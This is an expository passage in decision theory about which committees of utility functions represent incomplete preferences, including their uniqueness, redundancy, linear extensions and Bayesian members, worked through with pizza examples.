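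In *Multiperson Utility*, Shapley and Baucells (1998) used a closely related condition, properness, to prove that a committee exists. As Dubra and colleagues describe it, properness requires the set of acceptable shifts to have an interior, meaning that some acceptable shift remains acceptable after any small enough change in any direction. With finitely many outcomes, this is the same as having no opposed pair, because if the acceptable shifts span all directions, the sum of enough independent ones lies in the interior.

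McCarthy and colleagues give a weaker definition of properness that uses the relative interior, so it considers only changes in the directions that the acceptable shifts span. With finitely many outcomes, every preference that satisfies the axioms is proper in this weaker sense, including those with opposed pairs. Relative properness therefore helps with existence but does not make the minimal committee unique.

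Dubra and colleagues objected that no natural axiom about preferences seemed to correspond to properness. McCarthy and colleagues found one for the relative version. The axiom requires one ranked pair (x, y) such that, for every other ranked pair (s, t), some mixture of x and t is at least as good as the mixture of y and s in the same proportions. Intuitively, the improvement from t to s is at most finitely many times as large as the improvement from y to x. For the pizza agent, (both toppings, plain) is such a pair. For example, an even chance of both toppings or plain is at least as good as an even chance of plain or pepperoni. The pair (pepperoni, plain) fails because no improvement in pepperoni, however large, outweighs the improvement from plain to mushroom.

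### Three outcomes with opposed pairs

Suppose an agent ranks b above a and has no other preferences except those the axioms imply. It accepts a change exactly when the change moves probability from a to b and leaves the probability of c unchanged. The acceptable changes span one of the two dimensions.

The committee {(0, 0, 1), (0, 0, −1), (0, 1, 0)} represents this preference. The first member keeps the chance of c from falling, the second keeps it from rising, and the third keeps the chance of b from falling. No member is redundant. Without (0, 0, −1), for example, the agent would accept c in exchange for a.

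But (0, 1, 5) could replace the third member. As long as the chance of c stays fixed, the 5 has no effect. In terms of cones,

(0, 1, 5) = (0, 1, 0) + 5 · (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 5) + 5 · (0, 0, −1).

One of the two functions ties c with a for last place and the other ranks c first, so they are not rescaled copies of each other. Any number could replace the 5, so the third member's value for c is arbitrary. If we start with all four functions and remove redundant ones, the order of removal determines which version of the third member remains.

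Every minimal committee for this preference consists of rescaled copies of (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) and one other member, which gives b a higher value than a. In general, the preference determines which functions belong to opposed pairs, and it determines each remaining member of a minimal committee up to rescaling and adding functions from those pairs.

If the agent ranks no two different lotteries, even the number of members can vary. The committee {(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)} represents this preference, because it allows none of the three probabilities to fall, and they always sum to one. It is minimal, since without (0, 0, 1) the agent would accept any shift from c to a. A second minimal committee has four members:

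(1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0).

The first two utilities fix the chance of a and the other two fix the chance of b, so the chance of c is fixed too. Without (−1, 0, 0), the agent would accept a shift of probability from c to a, and similar arguments show that the other three utilities are also needed.

The three-member committee shows why we need a test for opposed pairs. No member is the negative of another, but the three add up to the constant 1, so the cone contains both (1, 0, 0) and its negative, (−1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1) − 1. With n outcomes, the same two constructions give minimal committees of n and 2n − 2 members. An agent that could not rank any two lotteries over the four pizzas would have one minimal committee of four and another of six.

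### Infinitely many extreme members

Even without opposed pairs, there may be no minimal committee. McCarthy and colleagues describe a family of preferences in which a gain in one dimension must be at least as large as the length of the change in the others. We can build one with the four pizzas. For a given change of lottery, let x, y and z be the changes in the chances of pepperoni, mushroom and both toppings. The agent accepts the change exactly when

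z ≥ √(x² + y²).

For example, if the chance of pepperoni falls by 0.3 and the chance of mushroom by 0.4, the chance of both toppings must rise by at least 0.5.

Each angle θ defines a function that gives 0 to plain, cos θ to pepperoni, sin θ to mushroom and 1 to both toppings. Its expected utility changes by x · cos θ + y · sin θ + z, which has a minimum over all angles of z − √(x² + y²). Together, these functions therefore form a committee. Each is extreme because the functions correspond to the points of a circle, and no point on a circle is a weighted average of other points in the disc.

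If the chance of both toppings in the example rises by only 0.49, the function with the values 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 falls by 0.01, while the functions (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) still rise. Any finite selection of angles would likewise allow some changes that the agent rejects. But any single function is redundant, since it is a limit of its neighbours on the circle, so no committee for this preference is minimal. For example, the functions with rational angles are enough, and they remain enough after we remove any finite number of them.

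Requiring committees to contain their limits restores a unique smallest committee. Evren (2012) proves a result of this kind in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, under a stricter unanimity rule where the agent strictly prefers p to q only if every member gives p a strictly higher expected utility. We fix two lotteries that the agent ranks strictly, and rescale every member so that it gives 1 to the better lottery and 0 to the worse one. Among committees of this form that satisfy Evren's conditions, the smallest consists of the extreme points of the largest, together with their limits. In the present example, the same construction also works under the ordinary rule. If we fix the value of having both toppings at 1 and the value of plain at 0, the largest committee becomes a disc, and the smallest committee that contains its limits is the circle around it.

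### When a finite committee exists

*Finite expected multi-utility representation* (Borie, 2020) is about preferences that a committee with finitely many members can represent. When there are finitely many outcomes, the Minkowski–Weyl theorem gives a test for whether such a committee exists. As Aryal states it, finitely many elements generate a convex cone exactly when the cone is the intersection of finitely many half-spaces. The set of acceptable shifts is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each committee member. So a finite committee exists exactly when finitely many acceptable shifts generate all the others as weighted sums with nonnegative weights.

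An agent therefore has a finite committee exactly when all its rankings follow, by the axioms, from a finite list of comparisons. For the pizza agent, it is enough that it ranks pepperoni above plain, ranks mushroom above plain, and is indifferent between the two even-chance lotteries. These three comparisons also gave the three conditions for belonging to the largest committee. For the agent in the circle example, no finite list is enough, because each direction in which pepperoni and mushroom can change requires its own comparison.

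In Aryal's setting, where an agent ranks finitely many sure outcomes, the list is always finite. Evren notes that with lotteries, the committee may have to be infinite even when there are only finitely many prizes. But if we learn an agent's preference by asking finitely many questions, and add only what the axioms imply, the resulting preference has a finite committee.

### First-order stochastic dominance

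Suppose lotteries pay 0, 1, 2 or 3 dollars. Under first-order stochastic dominance, lottery p is at least as good as q if p's chance of paying at least x dollars is no lower than q's for x = 1, 2 and 3. An even chance of 1 or 3 dollars dominates 1 dollar for sure. It is incomparable to 2 dollars for sure, because it gives a lower chance of at least 2 dollars but a higher chance of 3.

By definition, three threshold functions represent this preference, as in the olive example. The function tₖ gives 1 to sums of at least k dollars and 0 to smaller sums.

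| Prize | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ | 2t₁ + t₂ + 4t₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The last column shows how to break an increasing function into thresholds. The function (0, 2, 3, 7) rises by 2, then by 1, then by 4, and these steps are the weights. In general,

u = u(0) + [u(1) − u(0)] · t₁ + [u(2) − u(1)] · t₂ + [u(3) − u(2)] · t₃.

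The weights are non-negative exactly when u never falls as the prize grows, so the largest committee consists of all nondecreasing functions.

The thresholds are the extreme members of the set of increasing functions. If increasing functions add up to t₂, for example, each must be flat where t₂ is flat, between 0 and 1 and between 2 and 3, so each is a rescaled copy of t₂ or a constant. The set contains no opposed pair, because a function and its negative are both increasing only if they are constant. The three thresholds are therefore the only minimal committee, apart from rescaling, and every finite committee includes rescaled copies of all three.

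Each threshold describes an agent who cares only about reaching one particular sum. An agent with utility t₃ would give up a sure 2 dollars for a 1 per cent chance of 3 dollars and nothing otherwise. The full committee can represent an investor who ranks lotteries only when all increasing utility functions agree, but none of its minimal members looks like an ordinary investor's utility function. If the utility functions are meant to describe real subagents, it is unclear whether the extreme members have any special standing.

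If the prize can instead be any sum from 0 to 1 dollar, no finite committee represents first-order dominance. For any finite number of functions, there are two different lotteries with the same expected utility under all of them, but dominance never makes two different lotteries equally good. If we admit only continuous functions, as Dubra and colleagues do, we exclude the thresholds, because they jump. The largest committee then has no extreme members, because every non-constant increasing function in it splits into a lower and an upper part. For example, the function u(x) = x is the sum of min(x, ½) and max(x, ½), minus ½, and neither part is a rescaled copy of it.

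Dubra and colleagues also consider agents who rank more lotteries than dominance alone does. If such an agent satisfies the four axioms, it strictly prefers every dominating lottery exactly when it has a committee in which no member assigns a lower value to a larger sum and, for any two sums, at least one member assigns a strictly higher value to the larger. That member can differ from one pair of sums to another, as with the thresholds, so an agent who always prefers more money need not have a minimal committee in which every member assigns strictly higher values to larger sums.

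### Members that respect every strict preference

A function that rises with every strict improvement is called an Aumann utility, because Aumann looked for a single such function in his early work. An agent who maximizes the expected value of an Aumann utility never chooses a lottery that they consider worse than another available one. Maximizing u₁ can lead to such a choice, because pepperoni ties with both toppings for the highest value among the four pizzas, even though the agent prefers both toppings.

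Gorno (2017) proves in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* that, under the assumptions of the existence theorem of Dubra and colleagues, some committee consists entirely of Aumann utilities. The proof uses the result of Dubra and colleagues that at least one Aumann utility exists. They take a countable list of non-negative members v₁, v₂, … that is enough to represent the preference, divide each vₙ by 2ⁿ(1 + max vₙ) so that the sum converges, and add up the results. A strict improvement lowers no term and raises at least one, so it raises the sum. For the pizza agent, with the list u₁, u₂, the sum is u₁/4 + u₂/8. Adding ever larger multiples of the original members to such a function, as in the previous section, then gives a whole committee of Aumann utilities.

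For the pizza agent, the Aumann utilities are the functions a·u₁ + b·u₂ + c in which a and b are both positive. None is extreme, because each is a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂. Since every finite committee must contain copies of u₁ and u₂, a committee of Aumann utilities for this agent must be infinite. In the example with four money prizes, the Aumann utilities are the functions with three positive steps, such as (0, 2, 3, 7). The thresholds are not Aumann utilities, because each has two steps of zero.

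The same holds for any agent with at least one strict preference and at least one incomparable pair. Evren shows that no compact committee of Aumann utilities can represent such an agent, and every finite committee is compact. He derives this from a theorem by Schmeidler (1971) about continuous rankings, but for finite committees there is a direct argument. Suppose that all members of a finite committee are Aumann utilities. Let d be the change from one lottery to another that the agent strictly prefers, and let e be the change between two incomparable lotteries. Every member rises along d, while along e at least one member rises and at least one falls. Now add to e the smallest multiple of d for which no member falls. Along this combined change, at least one member stays constant, and any member that rose along e still rises. A small enough multiple of the combined change leads from one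 lottery to another that the agent strictly prefers. The constant member gives both lotteries the same utility, so it is not an Aumann utility, which contradicts the assumption.

The committee {2u₁ + u₂, u₁ + 2u₂} from the previous section is an example of this. Both members are Aumann utilities for the original pizza agent, but neither is an Aumann utility for the agent they represent together. For example, that agent strictly prefers a sure mushroom pizza to an even chance of pepperoni or plain, but the expected value of 2u₁ + u₂ is the same for both options.

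Evren's stricter unanimity rule avoids the problem by changing the preference. If the agent prefers p to q only when every member gives p strictly higher utility, a compact committee can consist entirely of Aumann utilities for the resulting preference. The drawback, as Evren acknowledges, is that the agent may fail to prefer an option that is better under some members and no worse under the others. An agent with the committee {u₁, u₂} would no longer prefer pepperoni to plain, since u₂ is the same for both.

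Gorno's conclusion does not extend to all preferences over larger sets of outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues show that if the set of outcomes is countable and the agent ranks lotteries with finitely many possible results, any preference that has a committee also has a committee of Aumann utilities. For uncountable sets, they give a counterexample that resembles stochastic dominance. The outcomes form an uncountable list in which earlier outcomes are better and every outcome except the last, if there is one, has an immediate successor. The committee has one member for each position in the list, and that member's expected utility for a lottery is the chance of a result at or before that position. An Aumann utility would have to fall strictly from each outcome to the next, which would leave uncountably many gaps that do not overlap. Each gap would contain a rational number, but there are only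 countably many rational numbers, so no Aumann utility exists even though the preference has a committee.

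## Committees for preferences without lotteries

An agent may rank sure outcomes without ranking any gambles over them. The unanimity rule works as before, but many more committees now represent the same preference. Wentworth's argument for subagents belongs to this setting because he considers an agent's ranking of outcomes and leaves the extension to uncertainty open.

### Order without intensity

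When the agent ranks only sure outcomes, we can apply any strictly increasing transformation to a member of the set without changing the preference that the set represents. If f is strictly increasing, then f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), so u and f(u) make the same comparisons. For example, a member that gives 0 to plain, 1 to mushroom, 2 to pepperoni and 3 to both toppings could give them 0, 1, 900 and 901 instead. This would be a large change if the agent ranked lotteries, because only the new numbers give a 1 per cent chance of pepperoni, with plain otherwise, a higher expected utility than a sure mushroom pizza. Without lotteries, the sizes of the gaps between utilities carry no information about the intensity of a preference.

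Weighted sums also lose their special role. We can still add u₁ + u₂ to the pizza committee, but we can also add functions that are not weighted sums of u₁ and u₂. One is the earlier function h, which gives 0 to the plain pizza and 1 to the others. Adding h changed the preference over lotteries, but it changes no ranking of sure outcomes. The largest committee now contains every function w that satisfies four inequalities:

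- w(pepperoni) ≥ w(plain) and w(mushroom) ≥ w(plain)
- w(both) ≥ w(pepperoni) and w(both) ≥ w(mushroom)

The equation w(plain) + w(both) = w(pepperoni) + w(mushroom) no longer applies, because it came from an indifference between two lotteries.

Committees with the same cone are still equivalent, but equivalent committees can have different cones, as {u₁, u₂} and {2u₁ + u₂, u₁ + 2u₂} do. Testing a committee no longer takes a linear program. With finitely many outcomes, we can go through the ordered pairs, of which the four pizzas form twelve, and check two things:

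- If x ≿ y, every member gives x at least as high a value as y.
- If x ≿ y does not hold, some member gives x a lower value than y.

If x and y are incomparable, the second condition applies in both directions, so one member must rank x strictly higher and another must rank y strictly higher. It doesn't matter by how much, or how those members rank other alternatives.

### Which preferences have a committee

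Proving that a committee exists is easier without lotteries. *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (Evren and Ok, 2011) shows that every reflexive and transitive ranking has a committee, even without a continuity axiom. For each outcome x, let eₓ give 1 to the outcomes that are at least as good as x and 0 to all others. If y ≿ z, then y is at least as good as everything that z is at least as good as, so no eₓ gives y a lower value than z. If y ≿ z does not hold, then e_z gives 1 to z and 0 to y. For the pizzas, this construction yields u₁, u₂, a constant function, and a function that gives 1 only to the pizza with both toppings. The last two are redundant.

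The construction needs one member per outcome. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, had proved earlier that continuous or semicontinuous committees exist for preferences that are "not too incomplete". A finite committee does not always exist. Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, gives a counterexample with countably many outcomes, which can be described using pizzas. The toppings are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each pizza has either a single topping or every topping but one. The agent prefers a pizza that lacks only topping j to a pizza that has only topping i, provided i and j differ, and ranks no other pairs.

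For each i, some member must rank "only i" above "all but i", because the two are incomparable. No member can do this for two toppings i and j, since it would then have to satisfy

only i > all but i ≥ only j > all but j ≥ only i.

The committee therefore needs a separate member for each topping. Dushnik and Miller (1941) use the same chain of inequalities in *Partially Ordered Sets* to show that the order dimension (the least number of members needed) can be any number.

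A complete preference can also lack a finite committee. Suppose pizzas vary continuously in their amounts of pepperoni and mushroom, and an agent always prefers more pepperoni, using mushroom only to break ties. Candeal recalls the classic result that no single utility function represents this ranking. If a finite committee did, the sum of its members would be such a function, because it would rise with every strict improvement. The functions eₓ still form a committee, but there are uncountably many of them.

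### Linear extensions and realizers

Only the order of a member's values matters, so we can treat each member as a ranking. Dushnik and Miller do this for partial orders, which are preferences without indifference between different outcomes. A linear extension of a partial order is a complete ranking without ties that keeps every comparison in the partial order. A set of linear extensions is a realizer if x ranks above y in the partial order exactly when x ranks above y in every extension. A realizer is thus a committee whose members each rank the outcomes without ties.

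Every partial order has a realizer. Dushnik and Miller derive this from a theorem of Szpilrajn, which implies that for any incomparable x and y, one linear extension puts x above y and another puts y above x. Collecting both extensions for every incomparable pair gives a realizer. With finitely many outcomes, we can build an extension from the bottom up, each time adding an outcome with no unplaced outcome below it. To put x above y, we first place y and everything below it.

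Bossert (1999), in *Intersection Quasi-Orderings*, handles indifference by treating each group of outcomes the agent is indifferent between as a single option, applying the result for partial orders, and then restoring the original outcomes. The committee members then rank two outcomes as tied only if the agent is indifferent between them.

Candeal turns a finite committee of utility functions into a realizer by letting the members break one another's ties in rotation. In the pizza committee, u₁ ties mushroom with plain and pepperoni with both toppings. Using u₂ to break these ties gives

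plain < mushroom < pepperoni < both,

and using u₁ to break the ties of u₂ gives

plain < pepperoni < mushroom < both.

These two rankings agree on everything except pepperoni and mushroom. For countable sets of outcomes, Candeal proves that a partial order has a finite committee exactly when it has a finite realizer. This equivalence can fail for uncountable sets. The agent that looks at pepperoni first has a complete ranking with no ties, so the ranking is a realizer by itself, but it has no finite committee of utility functions.

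### Two small pizzas and two large ones

An agent might have four options: a small pepperoni pizza (a), a small mushroom pizza (b), a large pepperoni pizza (c) and a large mushroom pizza (d). The agent prefers either large pizza to either small one. It can't compare the two small pizzas with each other, or the two large ones.

A linear extension must place a and b below c and d, but can order each pair either way. This gives four rankings:

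- a < b < c < d
- b < a < d < c
- a < b < d < c
- b < a < c < d

Two different pairs of these rankings represent the preference:

| Committee | One member | Other member |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | a < b < c < d | b < a < d < c |
| Crossed | a < b < d < c | b < a < c < d |

In the matched committee, one member favours mushroom in both sizes and the other favours pepperoni in both sizes. In the crossed committee, one member favours mushroom in small pizzas and pepperoni in large ones, and the other has the opposite tastes. In both committees, the two members rank c and d above a and b but disagree about the ranking within each size, so the committees represent the same preference.

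The member that favours b over a also favours d over c in the matched committee, but not in the crossed one. The preference gives no reason to choose one committee over the other. The descriptions of the pizzas, not the agent's ranking, may make the matched committee seem more natural, because they let us imagine someone who simply likes mushrooms.

The committee left after removing redundant members depends on which member is removed first. If we start with all four rankings and first remove a < b < c < d, only the crossed committee can remain. If we first remove a < b < d < c, only the matched one can. The agent is not indifferent between any two options, and its rankings connect all four of them. With lotteries over these options, these two conditions would rule out opposed pairs and make the minimal committee unique.

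### When there is only one two-member committee

For partial orders, we can use a graph to decide whether a two-member committee without ties is unique. The graph has a point for each outcome and a line between every two incomparable outcomes. We orient the graph by giving each line a direction, from lower to higher. An orientation is transitive if, whenever arrows lead from x to y and from y to z, an arrow also leads from x to z.

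The two members must disagree on every incomparable pair, because a pair they ranked the same way would be comparable. One member's arrows are therefore the reverse of the other's. Each member's arrows are also transitive. If the first member has arrows from x to y and from y to z, it ranks z above x, while the second ranks x above z. So x and z are incomparable, and the first member has an arrow from x to z.

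Conversely, every transitive orientation gives a committee. One member combines the agent's own rankings with the arrows, and the other combines them with the reversed arrows. Dushnik and Miller state without proof that both are linear extensions, but the proof is short. Each combined relation orders every pair exactly once, so it is a ranking unless it contains a cycle x < y < z < x. At least two steps of such a cycle, say x < y and y < z, would come from the same source, either the agent's rankings or the arrows. Each source is transitive, so that source would also give x < z, which contradicts z < x because no pair is ordered both ways.

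Reversing all the arrows in a transitive orientation of the incomparability graph only swaps the committee's two members. So a partial order with at least one incomparable pair has a unique two-member committee without ties exactly when this graph has a single transitive orientation up to reversal.

In the example with small and large pizzas, the graph consists of two separate lines, a–b and c–d. We can choose the direction of each line independently, which gives four transitive orientations and therefore two committees. With ten sizes and two toppings, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 orientations and 512 committees. If the agent cannot compare any two of three outcomes, the graph is a triangle, which has six transitive orientations, one for each order of its corners, and therefore three committees.

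The graph of the original four pizzas has one line, between pepperoni and mushroom. Its two orientations are reversals of each other, so the condition holds. The only two-member committee without ties consists of the two rankings that Candeal's method produced. The preference has no other linear extensions, so this is also the only committee of any size without ties.

Gallai (1967), in *Transitiv orientierbare Graphen*, developed the theory that explains when the arrows are independent. A module is a set of points such that each point outside the set has lines to all of them or to none. *On the structure of normalized models of circular-arc graphs* (2024) summarises Gallai's result that the transitive orientations of a graph come from independent choices for its modules. In our example, {a, b} and {c, d} are modules, which is why the attitudes to small and large pizzas can pair up either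 way. Gallai also proved that a prime graph, whose only modules are single points and the whole graph, has at most two transitive orientations. Some graphs that are not prime also have at most two. In the graph of the original pizzas, pepperoni and mushroom form a module, but there is still only one orientation up to reversal.

*Chains and unique transitive orientations of prime graphs* (Brignall, Mandrick and Vatter, 2026) gives a new proof of Gallai's theorem for prime graphs by tracing how the direction of one arrow forces the direction of another. Suppose lines join x to y and y to z, but no line joins x to z. The arrows on these two lines must then both point towards y or both point away from it, since otherwise transitivity would require an arrow between x and z. If such steps lead from one line to every other, choosing a direction for that line determines the directions of all the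 others.

We can see this by removing one comparison from the example. Suppose the agent no longer ranks the large pepperoni pizza (c) above the small mushroom pizza (b), but keeps its other rankings. The graph becomes the path a–b–c–d, which is prime. If the first arrow points from a to b, the second must point from c to b, and the third from c to d. The only two-member committee without ties is

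{a < c < b < d, b < a < d < c}.

The member that favours b over a now also favours d over c. The agent ranks one fewer pair than before, but only one two-member committee now represents its preference.

This uniqueness does not extend to larger committees. The three rankings a < c < b < d, a < b < d < c and b < a < c < d represent the same preference, and none is redundant. The second puts b above a but c above d. So we can conclude that the two attitudes belong together only if we already know that the committee has two members and that neither has ties.

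### Ties in the pizza committees

Allowing ties makes even the pizza committee non-unique. In every two-member committee, one member must rank pepperoni above mushroom. It may tie mushroom with plain or rank it higher, and it may tie both toppings with pepperoni or rank them higher. That gives four possible rankings:

- plain = mushroom < pepperoni = both
- plain = mushroom < pepperoni < both
- plain < mushroom < pepperoni = both
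- plain < mushroom < pepperoni < both

The other member has the same four possible rankings with the toppings exchanged. All sixteen combinations represent the preference, because wherever one member has a tie, the other ranks the better pizza strictly higher. So the preference does not determine whether mushroom affects the ranking of the member that favours pepperoni. Mushroom makes no difference in the first ranking, that of u₁, but in the last it raises a pizza's rank, though less than pepperoni does.

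Committee members without ties are Aumann utilities, which rise with every strict improvement. Two are enough for the four pizzas, but an agent that also ranks lotteries would need infinitely many. Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015) show in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders* that infinitely many continuous Aumann utilities are also needed whenever the options form a connected space, one that cannot be split into two separate open pieces. The four separate pizzas do not form such a space, but lotteries do, because mixtures link any two of them.

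### What lotteries add

Lotteries can determine which attitudes belong to the same committee member. In the earlier example of two small and two large pizzas, the agent prefers either large pizza to either small one. The two members of the matched committee assign a, b, c and d the values (0, 1, 2, 3) and (1, 0, 3, 2), while those of the crossed committee assign them (0, 1, 3, 2) and (1, 0, 2, 3). The table shows the expected utilities of four lotteries.

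| Even chance of | Matched: (0, 1, 2, 3) | Matched: (1, 0, 3, 2) | Crossed: (0, 1, 3, 2) | Crossed: (1, 0, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b or c | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| a or d | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| a or c | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| b or d | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The matched committee is indifferent between the first two lotteries and cannot compare the last two. The crossed committee cannot compare the first two and is indifferent between the last two.

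A single ranking of this kind can be enough, whatever the members' exact values. Suppose the agent finds an even chance of a or d at least as good as an even chance of b or c. Every member u of every committee for its preference must then satisfy u(a) + u(d) ≥ u(b) + u(c), or equivalently

u(d) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(a).

If a member favours b over a, the right-hand side is positive, so the member also favours d over c by at least as much. This rules out the crossed committee, however we transform its members.

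The inequality compares the sizes of two changes, and lotteries are only one way to obtain such comparisons. In *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders*, Pivato (2012) studies agents that directly rank changes from one state to another. If an agent considers the change from c to d at least as good as the change from a to b, we get the same inequality without using lotteries.

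If the agent ranks too few lotteries, however, the question remains open. Suppose it prefers c and d to a and b, and ranks only those lotteries whose order follows from these preferences by the axioms. Its largest committee contains every function that gives both c and d at least as high a value as a and b. The only minimal committee, apart from rescaling, has four members:

(1, 0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1).

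Any function u in the largest committee is a weighted sum of these plus a constant. If m is the smaller and M the larger of u(a) and u(b), the constant is m and the weights are u(a) − m, u(b) − m, u(c) − M and u(d) − M, all nonnegative.

Here, the member that ranks b above a is (0, 1, 1, 1), which gives c and d the same value. Each member of the minimal committee distinguishes either the two small pizzas or the two large ones, but not both. Adding (0, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1, 1) gives a function that ranks b above a and d above c, while adding (0, 0, 1, 0) gives one that ranks b above a and c above d. Adding either sum to the committee would not change how the agent ranks any lottery.

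## Committees whose members differ in beliefs as well as tastes

The lotteries so far had known probabilities, but many choices involve unknown ones. Suppose a pizza shop sells vouchers whose topping depends on tomorrow's weather. One voucher gives a pepperoni pizza if it rains and a mushroom pizza if it stays dry. Decision theorists call rain and dry weather "states". An act is an option that assigns a lottery over pizzas to each state. A voucher for the same pizza in every state is also an act.

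A committee member now needs a belief as well as a taste. If p(s) is the probability it assigns to state s, u is its utility function and f(s) is the lottery that act f gives in state s, then its value for f is

V(f) = the sum, over all states s, of p(s) · E(u, f(s)).

We call a member of this form a Bayesian. The unanimity rule is still that f ≿ g exactly when every member values f at least as highly as g.

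Wentworth conjectured in 2019 that a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers can represent any system that does not waste resources, even one whose choices depend on its history. He called the problem wide open. Decision theorists had by then proved several theorems showing that such a committee exists, but those theorems assume axioms like independence and continuity. Someone would still have to show that any system nobody can exploit satisfies those axioms.

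### Beliefs and stakes

In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) first derives a committee without assuming that tastes are the same in every state. There are finitely many states and outcomes, and the agent ranks one outcome as the best and another as the worst. The other axioms are those of the existence theorem for lotteries, applied to acts. Each committee member is a function v that assigns a number v(s, z) to each pair of a state s and an outcome z. For example, with two kinds of weather and four pizzas, a member is a list of eight numbers.

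The uniqueness theorem for lotteries carries over, except that we can add a different constant in each state. These constants drop out of every comparison because the entries of the difference between two acts sum to zero within each state.

Each v(s, z) is a single number, with no given split into a probability and a utility. For example, two members might have the same utility function u, except that each multiplies it by a factor, called the stake, that can vary with the weather.

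| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| First member: probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First member: stake | 1 | 1 |
| First member: product | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second member: probability | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Second member: stake | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| Second member: product | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The second member considers rain twice as likely as dry weather but cares twice as much about pizza when the weather is dry. Both members rank acts by ½ · E(u, f(rain)) + ½ · E(u, f(dry)), so we can't tell them apart by their choices between acts.

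Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, show that we can give a member any probabilities that are positive for the same states as before, and then divide v(s, z) by p(s) to find the matching utilities. For example, a 99 per cent probability of rain fits the table if the stakes are about 0.505 for rain and 50 for dry weather.

If we assume that tastes do not depend on the state, the stakes must be equal, and only the probabilities (1/2, 1/2) remain. The usual axiom for this, from Anscombe and Aumann, is that an agent who prefers one lottery to another in one state must also prefer it in every other state. An agent who prefers pepperoni in the rain and mushroom in dry weather violates this axiom. The axiom does not apply if the agent's preferences leave open that the original state has probability zero.

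But the axiom doesn't make the stakes equal, because multiplying a utility function by 3/4 or 3/2 leaves its ranking of lotteries unchanged. Both members in the table satisfy the axiom. Setting the stakes equal is a further convention, and Nau calls the resulting attribution of utilities "arbitrary and untestable". Seidenfeld and colleagues also decline to treat their pairs of probabilities and utilities as the agent's actual beliefs and values.

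The convention can therefore misdescribe an agent. Suppose someone walks home when it is dry, arrives hungrier, and cares twice as much about the pizza. They think the probability of rain is 2/3, but under the convention we would say they think it is 1/2. This error doesn't affect our predictions of their choices between acts, but it matters if we want to know what they, or a supposed subagent, believe about the weather.

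With equal stakes, we can set the utility of a plain pizza to 0 and the utility of one with both toppings to 1 in every state. A voucher for both toppings if it rains and a plain pizza otherwise then has a value equal to the probability of rain. The rest of this section uses this convention.

### Compromises that are not Bayesian

Suppose a committee has two Bayesian members. Member A gives rain a probability of 0.9 and has utility function u₁, so A values only pepperoni. Member B gives rain a probability of 0.1 and has utility function u₂, so B values only mushroom. The table shows what each pizza contributes to an act's value in each state.

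| State and pizza | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, pepperoni | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Rain, mushroom | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dry, pepperoni | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Dry, mushroom | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The sum A + B equals 0.9u₁ + 0.1u₂ in the rain and 0.1u₁ + 0.9u₂ in dry weather. It gives pepperoni the higher utility in one state and mushroom the higher utility in the other, so it does not combine one belief with one taste, and changing the stakes cannot make it do so. Yet we can add A + B to the committee without changing the preference, just as we could add u₁ + u₂ to {u₁, u₂}.

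Averaging the beliefs and the tastes separately produces a Bayesian who gives rain a probability of 0.5 and has the utility function ½u₁ + ½u₂. But adding this member to the committee would change the preference, as the following two acts show.

| Act | A | B | ½A + ½B | Average belief and average taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni if it rains, mushroom if dry | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| In any weather, an 80% chance of both toppings, otherwise plain | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

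A prefers the first act because A expects rain and wants pepperoni, while B prefers it because B expects dry weather and wants mushroom. The averaged Bayesian would veto a change that both A and B accept.

The same difficulty arises for any two Bayesians who differ in both beliefs and tastes. Suppose they have beliefs p and q and utility functions u and w, with the utility of plain pizza set to 0. A weighted sum of the two, with positive weights a and b, has the value a · p(s) · u(z) + b · q(s) · w(z) for pizza z in state s. This sum is a Bayesian only if the utilities in different states are multiples of a single function, which requires that p = q or that u and w are rescaled copies of each other. The Bayesians that we can add to a committee without changing its preference therefore need not form a convex set.

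A theorem by Seidenfeld and colleagues considers two Bayesians who have different beliefs and different tastes but rank at least one pair of prizes the same way. The only Bayesians who agree with all of the pair's shared strict preferences are the two themselves, so the set of possible members consists of two separate points.

For this agent, requiring Bayesian members removes most of the non-uniqueness. Apart from rescaled copies, {A, B} is the only committee of non-constant Bayesians that represents its preference. The requirement also excludes Aumann utilities, which rise with every strict improvement. The sum A + B is an Aumann utility, but Seidenfeld and colleagues note that no single Bayesian has this property. For example, A gives a mushroom pizza and a plain one the same value, although the agent prefers mushroom because of B.

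Other committees still allow redundant Bayesians. Suppose there are four members, which pair each of the beliefs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) with each of the tastes u₁ and u₂. Writing p and q for the beliefs, their sum in state s is

p(s)u₁ + p(s)u₂ + q(s)u₁ + q(s)u₂ = (p(s) + q(s)) · (u₁ + u₂).

This is a positive multiple of the Bayesian with the average belief and average taste, so that member is now redundant. Nau observes that committees of this kind arise naturally when someone assesses an agent's possible beliefs and tastes independently. He adds that no compelling axioms support pairing every belief with every taste.

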